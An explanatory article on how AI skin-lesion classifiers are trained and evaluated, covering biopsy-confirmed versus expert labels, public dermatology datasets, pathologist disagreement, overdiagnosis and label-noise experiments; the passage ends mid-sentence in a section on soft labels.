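# AI skin-lesion classification: biopsy-confirmed labels and deferral to doctors

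## How skin-lesion classifiers work and where their labels come from

A skin-lesion classifier is a program that estimates from a photograph which disease, if any, a mark on the skin represents. Its main use is to distinguish cancers from the far more common harmless spots that resemble them, so that patients who need a dermatologist see one soon enough. Developers train the program on thousands of photographs labelled with a diagnosis, then test it on other labelled photographs. Some labels come from a pathologist who examined the tissue under a microscope, but many come from a doctor who looked at the skin, or only at the photograph, and saw no need for a biopsy.

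### The lesions, and one patient's route to a diagnosis

The three most important cancers here are melanoma, basal cell carcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Melanoma grows from melanocytes, the cells that make skin pigment. It is rarer than the other two but much more dangerous because it tends to spread to other organs. Surgically removing it early is usually enough to cure it. Basal cell carcinoma seldom spreads, but it destroys surrounding tissue if untreated. Squamous cell carcinoma has a non-invasive early form called Bowen's disease.

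The most common melanoma look-alike is the nevus, or mole, a benign growth of melanocytes, the cells that give rise to melanoma. Seborrheic keratosis is a harmless, warty growth that appears later in life, and solar lentigo is a related flat lesion. When either is inflamed, it can look so much like melanoma that doctors often remove it to be sure. Other common look-alikes are dermatofibromas (small benign nodules) and angiomas (benign clusters of blood vessels). Tschandl, Rosendahl and Kittler (2018), in *The HAM10000 dataset, a large collection of multi-source dermatoscopic images*, sorted these conditions into seven classes and reported that the classes covered more than 95% of the pigmented lesions at their two clinics.

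There is no standard way to classify actinic keratosis, a scaly patch of sun damage that may progress to squamous cell carcinoma. Tschandl and his co-authors grouped it with Bowen's disease. *A dataset of skin lesion images collected in Argentina* labels it benign. For the test in *A 10-year-old CNN outperforms frontier LLMs for skin cancer diagnosis*, the dermatologist Magnus Lynch (2026) counted it among the lesions for which a doctor should not discharge the patient. Two classifiers with the same reported accuracy for "malignant" lesions may therefore have been tested on different tasks.

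Family doctors are often the first to see a skin problem and have less training in dermatology than specialists do (Kawahara and Hamarneh, 2019, *Visual Diagnosis of Dermatological Disorders*). When a patient shows them a changing mole, the next step is often dermoscopy, an examination of the skin through an illuminated magnifying lens that shows structures below the surface. A camera attached to the lens produces a dermoscopic image. *Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) puts experts' accuracy for melanoma at about 71% with the naked eye and 90% with the lens.

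A dermatologist then considers the image along with the patient's history and the rest of their skin. A mole that looks different from all its neighbours, known as an "ugly duckling", is more worrying than an odd-looking mole among many similar ones. If the doctor is still concerned, they take a sample of the lesion, called a biopsy, or remove the whole lesion. A laboratory fixes the tissue in formaldehyde, slices it and mounts it on slides. A pathologist then examines the slides and writes a report, a process called histopathology. Doctors treat the result as the definitive diagnosis, even though pathologists sometimes disagree about the same slide.

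### From labelled images to a decision

Most classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of arithmetic with millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers usually start with a network already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs, because the visual patterns it learned there (edges, textures, colour boundaries) are also useful for skin images. They replace its final layer with one that has an output for each skin diagnosis. Then they fine-tune the network by feeding it labelled skin images in small batches, measuring how far its output is from each label, and adjusting the weights slightly to reduce the difference.

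Training adjusts the weights θ to minimise an error E(φ(x; θ), y), where x is the image, φ the network and y the label. The error depends on the label rather than the actual disease, so if a melanoma is labelled "nevus", each pass through the data pushes the network towards calling it a nevus.

Training a classifier can take minutes or weeks. Lynch fine-tuned Inception v3, a network design from 2015, on 68,011 images in about twenty minutes on a single processor. The images came from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), a partnership of universities and companies. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, spent about two weeks training five network designs. They split their images into five parts and trained each design five times, holding out a different part each time so that every image was left out of training once.

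Testing on held-out images only works if they are completely separate from the training images. Public collections often contain several photographs of the same lesion, and a network that has trained on one of them has an unfair advantage on the others. Lynch therefore removed all other photographs of the test lesions, and of the patients who had them, from the training data.

Yan, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *A General-Purpose Multimodal Foundation Model for Dermatology*, introduced PanDerm, a single pretrained model meant to serve many dermatological tasks and several kinds of image. Starting from such a model may reduce the number of labels a developer needs, but evaluating the resulting system still requires trustworthy labels.

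The finished network returns a probability for each diagnosis it was trained on, and the probabilities add up to one. A lesion might score 0.60 for nevus, 0.25 for melanoma, 0.10 for seborrheic keratosis and 0.05 for basal cell carcinoma. Nevus is the most likely single diagnosis, but the two cancers together come to 0.30, and few doctors would send a patient home on those odds. Systems that sort patients therefore usually compare the total probability of cancer with a threshold chosen by people. This lesion would count as suspicious at a threshold of 0.20 but not at 0.40. A lower threshold catches more cancers but also flags more harmless moles.

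The table gives invented counts for 1,000 lesions at one threshold. Its columns group the lesions by the reference standard, the diagnosis treated as correct when scoring the test. Machine-learning papers call this "ground truth".

| | Cancer | Not cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 270 | 365 |
| Cleared | 5 | 630 | 635 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of cancers that the test flags, here 95 of 100, or 95%. Specificity is the share of non-cancers that it clears, here 630 of 900, or 70%. Negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of cleared lesions that are not cancer, here 630 of 635, or 99.2%.

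NPV is the figure a patient who has just received the all-clear would want, but it is easy to misread because it rises as cancer gets rarer. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but only 20 of the 1,000 lesions are cancers, NPV rises to 99.9%. A program that cleared all 1,000 lesions without examining them would have an NPV of 98% while missing all 20 cancers. An NPV therefore means little unless we know how common cancer was among the lesions tested.

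Many papers also report the area under the ROC curve, which summarises sensitivity and specificity over all thresholds. It measures how well a network ranks lesions by risk. As Kawahara and Hamarneh point out, a network can score well on this measure and still make wrong predictions, since a clinic has to use a single threshold.

### Five sources of labels

Histopathology is the strictest source of labels, and dataset builders check and filter the diagnoses before using them. For HAM10000, a public collection of 10,015 dermoscopic images from Vienna and Queensland, Tschandl and colleagues compared each pathology diagnosis with its image and re-examined the slide when the two seemed not to match. They excluded cases with ambiguous reports, such as those that favoured a nevus without ruling out an early melanoma. This makes the labels cleaner but also removes some of the lesions that doctors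 find hardest, so a classifier tested on the remaining images probably faces easier cases than it would in a clinic.

A clinic can label a mole benign without a biopsy if repeated photographs show no change. The required follow-up varies. The HAM10000 team asked for no change over three visits or a year and a half. Rotemberg, Kurtansky and colleagues (2020), in *A Patient-Centric Dataset of Images and Metadata for Identifying Melanomas*, accepted six months, though a slow-growing melanoma might change little in that time.

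Reflectance confocal microscopy images living skin at nearly single-cell resolution without cutting it. It is a minor source of labels, used in HAM10000 to verify some benign keratoses on the face.

Many labels come from a single dermatologist's opinion, which is sometimes only implied. The Argentine collection used the treating dermatologist's diagnosis for some unbiopsied lesions and a group's consensus for others. For *The SLICE-3D dataset*, Kurtansky, D’Alessandro and colleagues (2024) cropped individual lesions out of whole-body photographs and gave a "weak" benign label to any lesion with no record of a biopsy. A dermatologist had seen these lesions during a full skin examination and had not found them concerning, but in most cases nobody had recorded a diagnosis for the individual lesion.

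Consensus labels, which rest on agreement among several experts, also vary in strength. For HAM10000, two authors had to reach the same unequivocal benign diagnosis independently. For the 2019 ISIC challenge, a public competition for classifiers, Combalia and colleagues required at least three dermatologists to agree unanimously. *PAD-UFES-20* (Pacheco, Lima and colleagues, 2020), from Brazil, relied on up to three senior dermatologists who saw the patient in person, which gives more information than a picture does. ISIC records have a field for how each diagnosis was confirmed, so developers can separate these labels rather than pool them in one accuracy figure that hides the difference.

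### The mix in the public collections

| Collection | Size | Share with a tissue diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 (2018) | 10,015 images | 53.3% |
| ISIC archive in February 2018 | 13,786 images | 26.3% |
| ISIC 2020 challenge, training set | 33,126 images | 6.1% |
| SLICE-3D, ISIC 2024 challenge | 401,059 images | 0.3% |
| MILK10k (2025) | 5,240 lesions | 95.7% |

Pathology confirmed about half the labels in HAM10000, but the share varies widely by source and diagnosis. It confirmed the labels of all 2,259 images from the Queensland practice, but only 1.2% of the 3,954 from a mole-monitoring system in Vienna, where 3,720 of the images show nevi. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) used every biopsy-verified melanoma and nevus image in the collection, which came to 3,611 of the 7,818 images with those two labels. Only benign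 lesions could be labeled without a biopsy, so the 3,611 must include all 1,113 melanoma images. The remaining 2,500 or so are nevi, which means that about 37% of the 6,705 nevus images have a tissue diagnosis. The other nevus labels came from dermatologists.

If one camera system supplies most of the unbiopsied moles and hardly any melanomas, a network can also lower its training error by recognising the camera. Kurtansky and colleagues warn that collections from several sources differ in colour and lighting, and that a network that relies on such differences may fail on new patients.

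The wider ISIC archive has relied less on biopsy for its labels as it has grown. In mid-2026 it listed 549,571 public images. About 78% of these came from two sources: 399,991 weakly labelled images from SLICE-3D and 31,118 images of benign lesions from the 2020 challenge set that nobody biopsied. *A Global Atlas of Digital Dermatology to Map Innovation and Disparities* (2026) counts 1,135,082 unique images across 29 public datasets, and SLICE-3D alone makes up more than a third of them.

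Other parts of the archive consist mostly of lesions that doctors had biopsied or removed. *BCN20000* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2019) contains 19,424 dermoscopic images collected in Barcelona, most of them of hard-to-diagnose lesions that surgeons had removed. *MILK10k* (2025) pairs a close-up with a dermoscopic image for each of 5,240 lesions from five centres and covers 48 diagnoses. Doctors had biopsied or excised 5,016 of the lesions. It is the best collection in the table for a developer who wants both benign and malignant labels to be based on tissue samples. ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* adds a separate test set with the same 11 broad categories.

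### Why benign lesions seldom reach a pathologist

Many lesions have no biopsy-confirmed label simply because there are too many to biopsy. SLICE-3D holds 401,059 lesions from 1,042 patients, an average of about 385 each, and no doctor could justify cutting out all of them. Biopsy takes time, costs money, leaves a wound, and can cause complications. Kawahara and Hamarneh cite a study in which 29% of patients had complications afterwards, mainly infection. Doctors therefore biopsy only the lesions that worry them. *Reflectance Confocal Microscopy Integrated With Dermoscopy in a Real‐World Tertiary Referral Cohort* reports that even in a specialist referral service, 832 of 1,057 lesions had no tissue diagnosis.

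Doctors biopsy mainly the lesions that look suspicious. This is good medicine, but it makes benign lesions with biopsy-confirmed labels different from those labelled without a biopsy. In the 2020 challenge set, doctors had biopsied 1,424 lesions that turned out benign and 584 that were melanomas. Lynch, who tested only biopsied lesions from MILK10k, notes that these are harder to diagnose because they had worried a clinician enough to be removed. A classifier's specificity on such lesions tends to understate its specificity on ordinary ones.

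The benign lesions without a tissue sample are mostly ordinary, and nearly all of their labels are surely right. But they were labeled benign because they looked benign, and for the same reason no one took a sample to check. A melanoma that looked harmless to a dermatologist would be labeled benign too, and nothing in the data would reveal the error. Rotemberg and colleagues had two dermoscopy experts review the 2020 images in sets of 30 that shared a diagnosis, and removed 2.7% of the images because the labels looked wrong. This kind of review can catch a label that doesn't fit the picture, but not a cancer that looks like a mole.

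### Three meanings of "defers to doctors"

Makers and researchers often say that a doctor makes the final decision when a classifier is used. This can describe any of three arrangements, which have quite different risks.

In an advisory arrangement, the system shows its probabilities or suggested diagnosis, and a clinician examines every patient and decides. In the invented table above, the program cleared five of the 100 cancers. A doctor would still examine those five patients, but the reassuring output could lead the doctor to dismiss a correct suspicion.

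An abstaining system acts on its own output when its confidence is high and otherwise passes the case to a clinician, which is deferral in the strict sense. It might clear lesions with a cancer probability under 0.02, refer those above 0.50, and defer on everything in between. This works only if the probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that about two in every hundred lesions scored at 0.02 are cancers. Abstaining systems also have trouble with unfamiliar diseases, because an ordinary classifier has to spread its probability over the diagnoses it was trained on. As Combalia and colleagues explain, it will therefore assign a disease absent from its training data to one of the familiar categories instead of flagging it as new.

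In the remaining arrangement, the system clears lesions it rates benign and sends the others to a doctor. DERM, made by the London company Skin Analytics, can be used this way. The company's *Real-world performance of a CE Class III Artificial Intelligence* describes discharging patients whose lesions are classified as benign and sending those with malignant or premalignant classifications for urgent review by a dermatologist. Doctors may see none of the patients the system clears, though some clinics add a second read, in which a clinician reviews the cases marked for discharge. Without a second read, the patients with the five missed cancers in the table would be sent home. Their lesions would also be unlikely to reach a pathologist soon, so the clinic might not learn of the mistake until a patient came back.

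## Agreement studies: how often dermatologists and pathologists differ

A biopsy-confirmed label usually records one pathologist's opinion of a few thin slices of tissue. Developers can rely on it only if another pathologist, or the same one on another day, would give the same answer. Researchers test this by showing the same slides to many pathologists. Agreement is good for ordinary moles and thick melanomas but poor for the lesions in between.

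### What a biopsy adds to a dermatologist's opinion

Haggenmüller, Wies and colleagues (2025), in *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, studied 792 pigmented lesions that eight German university hospitals removed as suspected melanomas. A dermatologist recorded a diagnosis for each lesion, a local pathologist read the slide, and eight outside experts later reviewed a scan of the slide. The dermatologist's leading diagnosis differed from the local pathologist's in 28% of cases and from the expert panel's in a third.

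Most of these differences were false alarms. In 168 of the 264 disagreements, the dermatologist had suspected a melanoma and the panel ruled it out, while in 35 the panel found a melanoma after the dermatologist had favoured another diagnosis. The panel disagreed with 18% of diagnoses even when dermatologists had given them the top confidence score. All these lesions looked worrying enough to remove, so disagreement would be less common for ordinary moles.

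Diagnoses made from photographs are even less reliable. Kawahara and Hamarneh describe a study of 256 biopsied lesions in which dermatologists were right 72% of the time when they examined the patient with dermoscopy, but only 55% of the time when they had dermoscopic photographs and the patient's history. Images also give limited information about how deep a melanoma has grown. A melanoma in situ is confined to the outer layer of the skin, while an invasive one has grown deeper. In *Can Dermoscopy Be Used to Predict if a Melanoma Is In Situ*, seven observers tried to tell the two apart in 184 melanomas, and their individual agreement with the pathology report ranged from 67% to 76%.

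### The same slides, read by 187 pathologists

Joann Elmore, a physician and researcher, once had a skin biopsy that received three different diagnoses, ranging from benign to invasive melanoma. The experience led to a large study, *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations* (Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues, 2017), which assembled 240 biopsies of moles, melanomas and lesions in between, and divided them into five sets of 48. In ten US states, 187 practising pathologists each read one set at their own microscope. Participants assigned the same set took turns with the same glass slides, so 36 to 39 people judged each lesion from the same tissue.

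The pathologists chose from 56 diagnostic terms and, between them, gave the average lesion ten different ones. Many of these terms lead to the same treatment, so the researchers used the MPATH-Dx scheme to sort them into five classes, ranging from lesions that need no further treatment to melanomas that need wide surgery and possibly further treatment. The reference standard was the consensus of three experienced dermatopathologists (pathologists specialising in skin), who read each slide independently before discussing it.

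At least eight months later, 118 of the participants read the same glass slides again without knowing they had seen them before. "Atypical" in the table means the cells or their arrangement look abnormal.

| Class | Typical diagnoses | Readings that matched the consensus | First readings that the same pathologist repeated |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Common or mildly atypical nevus | 92% | 77% |
| II | Moderately atypical nevus | 25% | 35% |
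| III | Severely atypical nevus, melanoma in situ | 40% | 60% |
| IV | Early invasive melanoma | 43% | 63% |
| V | Thicker invasive melanoma | 72% | 83% |

Overall, pathologists repeated their own diagnosis of a slide 67% of the time. Differences in training cannot explain why a pathologist changes their own diagnosis, so much of the disagreement between pathologists must come from individuals judging the same slide inconsistently.

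Agreement is low in the middle classes partly because they divide a continuum. Pathologists grade features such as atypia by eye, and as Elmore and colleagues point out, nobody had rigorously established how reliable the criteria were or how well they predicted disease. A lesion near a boundary can easily be put in either class. Lesions in the middle classes can also be misread in both directions, whereas a class I lesion can only be misread as a higher class.

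The participants also had a higher threshold for abnormality than the expert panel. They placed class II lesions in class I in 63% of readings, and in a class above II in only 13%. For class IV lesions, a third of the readings fell in class III and another 15% in class I or II. No biological test shows that the panel's threshold was the right one, so these readings may not all be errors. The researchers tried two other reference standards, the most common diagnosis among the participants with specialist training and the most common among all 187. Disagreement in the three middle classes stayed above 40% with both.

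The scheme is also a problem for anyone training a classifier to separate benign from malignant lesions, because class III contains both severely atypical nevi, which are benign, and melanomas in situ, which count as malignant. Two pathologists can agree that a lesion belongs in class III and still give it opposite labels.

Elmore and colleagues chose many difficult lesions. Only 10% of their cases were class I, compared with 83% in the records of a large US health plan. After adjusting for this, they estimated that an expert panel would confirm 83% of diagnoses in ordinary practice, lower the class of 8% and raise the class of 9%. The panel would move 16% of invasive melanoma diagnoses down to class I or II, but only 0.5% of class I and II diagnoses up to invasive melanoma. A "melanoma" label is thus much less reliable than a "benign" one, though the two mistakes occur in nearly equal numbers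 because benign biopsies are so numerous.

Labels from routine care may be somewhat better than these results suggest. The participants had one slide per lesion and could not order special stains or ask a colleague, as they might have done at work.

### Kappa, with a worked example

Two people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Kappa measures how much better than luck they did.

In Elmore's study, two pathologists reading the same slide chose the same class 54.8% of the time. Across all readings, they chose class I 29.1% of the time, class II 12.9%, class III 21.6%, class IV 15.5% and class V 20.8%. If both had picked classes at random in those proportions, they would both have picked class I in 0.291 × 0.291, or 8.5%, of cases. Adding the same product for the other four classes gives a chance agreement of 21.6%. Then

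κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.548 − 0.216) / (1 − 0.216) = 0.42.

The pathologists therefore achieved 42% of the possible agreement beyond chance. Kappa was 0.57 between pathologists' readings and their own earlier ones. Researchers commonly call values from 0.4 to 0.6 "moderate" and from 0.6 to 0.8 "substantial".

Kappa depends on the mix of cases. If two pathologists each call 95% of slides benign, they will agree on 90.5% by chance alone, so 95% agreement gives a kappa of only 0.47. Ordinary kappa also counts all disagreements equally, whether they are near misses or confusions between a mole and an advanced melanoma. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses. *Dysplastic Nevi and Superficial Borderline Atypical Melanocytic Lesions* cites a test in which 16 melanoma-pathology experts had a weighted kappa of 0.70 to 0.72 with the same five classes. Those figures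 are not directly comparable with Elmore's 0.42.

### Newer studies of hospital cases

The eight experts in the German study sorted lesions into invasive melanoma, melanoma in situ, nevus and everything else. Their overall kappa was 0.70, but it was 0.43 for melanoma in situ. They were unanimous on 424 of the 792 lesions, but on only 10 of the 73 whose final label was melanoma in situ.

The panel also replaced the local pathologist's diagnosis in 118 cases, or 15%. Of these lesions, 41 lost a melanoma diagnosis and at least 15 gained one, so about 7% of the labels would have changed in a dataset that only separates melanoma from everything else.

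Disagreement can be much higher among lesions that one institution sends to another for review. *Interobserver variability in histopathologic diagnosis of melanocytic neoplasms* (Alexander, Park and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,491 melanocytic lesions that Washington University in St. Louis had reviewed after an outside diagnosis. The two diagnoses differed in 33% of cases. Outside pathologists had called 154 of the lesions uncertain while still recommending a treatment. The review changed 122 of those diagnoses, roughly seven in ten of them to benign. Doctors often ask for a review because a case is difficult, so 33% is probably well above the rate for routine biopsies.

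As with melanoma, pathologists can disagree about squamous cell carcinoma, which can resemble a common wart under the microscope, particularly in a small or shallow sample. Petzold, Wessely and colleagues (2025), in *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens*, asked six dermatopathologists to tell the two apart on 73 slides. All six agreed on 43 slides (59%), and they split evenly on five.

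Unanimity gets harder to reach as a panel grows, so disagreement on 41% of the slides does not mean that the experts got 41% wrong. Six readers who each erred independently on one slide in twelve would also be unanimous on only about 59%. More troublingly, most of the six experts favoured a wart on four slides originally labelled carcinoma, and all six did on at least one of these. Petzold and colleagues suggest that pathologists may choose carcinoma when unsure, to avoid missing a cancer. Unlike the original pathologists, the experts saw no clinical information, but the researchers found no sign that it would have resolved the disputed cases.

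### Adamson and Welch's argument about overdiagnosis

Even if every pathologist agreed on a diagnosis, it might not show whether the lesion would harm the patient. Adamson and Welch (2019), in *Machine Learning and the Cancer-Diagnosis Problem*, argue that early cancer has no gold standard. In a passage quoted by Healthcare IT News, they describe cancer as a tumour "destined to cause symptoms". That process takes years, but a slide shows the tissue at only one moment. Some lesions look like cancer under the microscope but would never have harmed the patient. Finding and treating them is called overdiagnosis.

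A classifier trained on pathology labels learns to find whatever pathologists call cancer, including cancers that would never cause harm. *Artificial intelligence is prone to overdiagnosis* (Riboldi, 2020) summarises the argument that fast, cheap image analysis may also encourage doctors to order more examinations. More examinations lead to more biopsies of subtle lesions, which pathologists find hardest to judge. The software may apply a diagnostic threshold more consistently than people do, but that does not make the threshold right. An accuracy test would not reveal the overdiagnosis, because it would count as correct every overdiagnosed melanoma the software flagged.

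Overdiagnosis of melanoma is probably common. *Impact of alternative diagnostic labels for melanoma in situ on management choices* reports that Australian doctors now diagnose melanoma in situ more than twice as often as invasive melanoma, while deaths from melanoma have stayed flat. *Trends in histological subtypes of cutaneous melanoma in the Netherlands* cites a review of 28 studies with estimates of overdiagnosis from 29% to 60%. The range is wide because researchers rarely have an unscreened population for comparison and do not know how untreated early melanomas behave. Flat mortality alone does not establish overdiagnosis, because deaths would also stay flat if melanoma were becoming more common and earlier surgery were saving the additional patients.

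Pathologists at Massachusetts General Hospital re-read 20-year-old slides without knowing the original diagnoses. According to *Melanoma Diagnosis in the Mihm Era*, they classified about a third of the former atypical nevi as melanomas. The tissue was the same, so the threshold for diagnosing melanoma had clearly moved, although only the patients' later health could show which reading was better.

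### Ways to improve the label

The most direct remedy is an adjudication panel, a group of pathologists who read each slide and settle on one diagnosis. The German panel reached a majority on 91% of lesions. The other 72 took the diagnosis of its most experienced member, who diagnosed invasive melanoma more often than any of the other seven. That member's diagnosis was invasive melanoma for 37 of the 72, so nearly a fifth of the dataset's 199 invasive melanoma labels depend on one person. Panels are good at catching individual mistakes, but they cannot correct a diagnostic threshold that all their members share. They also take a lot of work. Only eight of the 18 experts invited finished the slides.

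One of the German hospitals seems to have achieved much of the benefit in routine care. The panel disagreed with that hospital's pathologists in 5.7% of cases, compared with 17.5% to 19.3% at the other hospitals with enough cases to compare. There, two pathologists must confirm every melanoma, the laboratory routinely uses additional stains on suspicious lesions, and dermatologists often share findings from confocal microscopy. The comparison cannot separate the effects of these practices, and the hospital may have had easier cases.

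To preserve disagreement in the training data, Adamson and Welch propose that a diverse panel label each case as unanimously cancer, unanimously not cancer, or disputed. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (Lionetti, Gröger and colleagues, 2025) points out that majority voting discards this information, because a six-to-four vote and a unanimous one produce the same label. In the Miami Herald's *Using artificial intelligence to diagnose cancer could mean unnecessary treatment*, Adamson and Welch add that a patient with a disputed early cancer has reason to be more optimistic than one whose cancer is obvious to everyone. But the size of the disputed group would depend heavily on the panel. The German study, with eight readers and four diagnoses, would have put 46% of its lesions in that group.

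Pathologists have also revised their categories. The 2023 version of MPATH-Dx has four classes and groups severely atypical nevi with melanoma in situ as lesions with a low risk of becoming invasive. This should reduce disagreements that don't affect treatment, since both usually need wider removal. But *Pre and post-analytical guidelines for the microscopic diagnosis of melanoma* describes the scheme as optional and little used, and a developer who wants a benign-or-malignant label still has to decide which lesions in that class are malignant.

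Genetic tests have so far only modestly improved agreement on the hardest cases. In *The impact of next generation sequencing on interobserver agreement*, 32 experienced dermatopathologists diagnosed 39 difficult lesions of one rare type before and after seeing gene-sequencing results. Their agreement score rose from 0.41 to 0.51.

The patient's eventual outcome is the label that best fits Adamson and Welch's definition. But after a melanoma is removed, the outcome usually can't show whether it was dangerous, because a patient who stays well may have been cured or may never have been at risk. The Lown Institute's *How AI-powered cancer screening could impact overuse* reports proposals to use autopsies and trials of watchful waiting instead. Autopsies can reveal cancers that people had but did not die from. Watchful waiting is harder to justify for melanoma, because surgery is minor and leaving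 a dangerous melanoma untreated can be fatal.

### Disagreement, error and ambiguity

Agreement figures measure how consistently readers give the same diagnosis, though people often quote them as error rates. They can be calculated without knowing which diagnosis is right. If there is a single correct diagnosis, low agreement means that some readings are wrong, since two conflicting diagnoses cannot both be true. But high agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because readers can make the same mistake. If every pathologist adopted the same low threshold for melanoma, kappa would rise to 1 and overdiagnosis might get worse.

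An error against outcome is a diagnosis that proves wrong about how the lesion behaves, as when a mole diagnosed as harmless later spreads. Elmore's study and the 2025 and 2026 studies did not measure this, because they did not follow patients to see which diagnosis proved correct. Their reference standards were other pathologists' opinions.

A lesion is ambiguous when the available tissue does not contain enough information to diagnose it. Petzold's three-against-three splits may be examples. In 11 German cases, by contrast, all eight experts agreed with one another and disagreed with the local pathologist. Those lesions were probably not ambiguous, at least on the slides the panel saw, and a second reader might well have corrected the label. Adding readers can reveal the uncertainty in an ambiguous case but cannot resolve it.

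### Where biopsy is dependable

Most basal cell carcinomas look distinctive under the microscope, and pathologists seldom confuse them with anything harmless. Direct evidence is limited but reassuring. In *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Virtual Histopathology* (2026), seven raters agreed fully on the main diagnosis for 13 of 16 specimens, which came from a set of basal and squamous cell carcinomas and benign skin. Very small or shallow samples can still lead to a wrong diagnosis.

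Biopsy is also dependable for advanced melanoma. In Elmore's study, 86% of readings of class V lesions diagnosed invasive melanoma, including some that put the lesion in the earlier invasive class. A majority of the German panel agreed on 93 of the 96 invasive melanomas thicker than a millimetre, and the panel was unanimous on 74. Biopsy is also fairly dependable for common moles.

A single pathologist's label is much less reliable for moderately and severely atypical nevi, melanoma in situ, thin invasive melanoma, and squamous cell carcinomas that resemble warts. Among the 103 invasive melanomas up to a millimetre thick, the German panel was unanimous on 23 and reached no majority on 34. Haggenmüller and colleagues note that thin melanomas make up most of those found by skin cancer screening. The labels are therefore least certain for many of the cancers that a screening classifier should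 catch.

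## Training experiments: what a classifier learns from expert and from biopsy labels

Training teaches a network to reproduce its labels, whether or not they are right. If doctors' mistakes were random, a network could still learn the correct pattern, because correct labels would outnumber wrong ones among similar images. But if doctors tend to misjudge the same kind of lesion, the network cannot distinguish their mistake from a correct rule. Researchers have tested this by training the same network on the same images with different labels.

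### One set of images with two sets of labels

In *Effects of Label Noise on Deep Learning-Based Skin Cancer Classification*, Hekler, Kather and colleagues (2020) ran an early controlled test on 804 dermoscopic images of biopsied lesions, 402 melanomas and 402 nevi, from HAM10000 and the wider ISIC archive. Each image had a biopsy result and a second label from an earlier study, in which dermatologists at nine German university hospitals judged the images in online questionnaires. An average of 21 doctors assessed each image, and their majority vote became its expert label.

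The vote misclassified 141 melanomas as nevi and 136 nevi as melanomas, for a sensitivity of 64.9% and a specificity of 66.2%. The two sets of labels therefore disagreed on 277 images, or about a third.

The researchers trained a standard network, ResNet-50, on each set of labels and scored both versions against each set. They tested only on the 384 images from HAM10000, because that collection records which photographs show the same lesion. They averaged the results of ten runs.

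| Training labels | Accuracy against the vote | Accuracy against biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologists' vote | 75.0% | 64.2% |
| Biopsy | 64.5% | 73.8% |

The network trained on the doctors' votes matched the biopsy 64% of the time. A developer who had only those votes to test it against would have reported an accuracy of 75%, the highest figure in the table. The doctors' vote itself matched the biopsy on 65% of the test images, with a sensitivity of 71.8% and a specificity of 58.7%. The network's sensitivity was 69.7% and its specificity was 59.1%.

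Similar totals don't prove that the network made the same mistakes as the doctors, but the published figures allow a rough check. With only two possible diagnoses, a network that disagrees with a wrong vote must be right, so its two accuracy figures can be combined to estimate how often it was right when the doctors' vote was right and when the vote was wrong. Both networks were right on about 80% of the images that most of the doctors had judged correctly. The benefit of biopsy labels came almost entirely from the images that most of the doctors had misjudged, where the biopsy-trained network was right about 63% of the time and the vote-trained network only about 35%.

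The experiment was small and used a single network design. It covered only biopsied lesions, and Hekler and colleagues expect accuracy to rise if easier cases are included. The voters saw only photographs, and junior dermatologists filled in 92 of the 144 questionnaires, so the vote was probably less accurate than a specialist's in-person diagnosis. The biopsy labels also contain errors, since pathologists often disagree about early melanomas.

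The mix of errors was also unusual, with the vote missing melanomas and raising false alarms in almost equal numbers. In SLICE-3D, by contrast, Kurtansky and colleagues took every cancer label from a pathology report, so any errors in the expert labels are missed cancers, which are surely far rarer than one in three. The ten-point loss in Hekler's experiment is therefore a poor estimate of the damage from label errors in SLICE-3D. But a network trained on missed melanomas labeled benign will still tend to classify similar ones as benign.

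### Signs that a biopsy cannot check

A biopsy cannot provide some labels. A developer may want a classifier to identify the visible signs behind its diagnosis, such as the branching blood vessels typical of basal cell carcinoma. A pathologist can confirm the cancer from a biopsy but cannot tell whether those vessels were visible through a dermatoscope.

In *Concordance in Basal Cell Carcinoma Diagnosis* (2024), Silva-Clavería, Matas and colleagues asked four dermatologists to mark seven such signs on dermoscopic images that family doctors had sent to a hospital in Seville. On the 204 test images, the four agreed almost completely about which lesions were basal cell carcinomas (kappa was 0.91 in the results section but 0.99 in the abstract). Biopsy confirmed 88 of the 91 lesions that doctors had sampled. But on average, two dermatologists marked exactly the same signs on only 128 of the 204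 images.

The researchers then trained the same network twice on another 1,230 images, first with one dermatologist's labels and then with a consensus of all four. They computed the consensus by expectation maximisation, which uses the four opinions to estimate how likely each sign is to be present, then uses those estimates to work out how often each dermatologist is wrong. It then repeats both steps, giving more weight to the dermatologists who seem more reliable.

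The two networks found the same signs on only 55.5% of the test images, and on almost 13% they differed on two or more signs. The choice of labeller can therefore change a classifier's explanation even when the diagnosis is not in doubt. The experiment cannot show which network was more accurate, because there is no independent record of the signs. The researchers also did not compare two networks trained on identical labels, which would have differed somewhat by chance too.

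The consensus method seems to have mattered little, since simple majority voting gave the same labels as expectation maximisation on 200 of the 204 test images. Both methods have the weakness that if three of the four dermatologists overlook a sign, the one who notices it will look unreliable.

A bias shared by the labellers can pass into the network in the same way. In *When Annotation Patterns Are Learned*, Li, Bigliardi-Qi and colleagues (2026) examined SkinCon, a collection of clinical photographs in which dermatologists had marked visible signs. Among patients with the same disease, the odds that the dermatologists marked erythema (redness) were 0.17 times as high on dark skin as on light skin. Redness is harder to see on dark skin, so many of the missing marks may be oversights. A network trained on these labels showed the same pattern on new images, with an odds ratio of 0.25, even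 though it was not given the patients' skin types.

Unlike Hekler's team, Li and colleagues had no biopsy results to show which labels were wrong. They looked for mentions of redness in captions by other dermatologists, but they could use only 109 images for this comparison, and the result was inconclusive. Those dermatologists had also seen only the photographs. The network copied the difference, some of which may be real.

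### Labels that keep the disagreement

Soft labels record the share of experts who chose each diagnosis, so they preserve the disagreement that a majority vote discards. If five of eight pathologists call a lesion melanoma and three call it a nevus, the majority label is 1 for melanoma and 0 for nevus, while the soft label is 0.625 for melanoma and 0.375 for nevus.

The difference affects training through the error that the network tries to reduce. The usual choice is cross-entropy,

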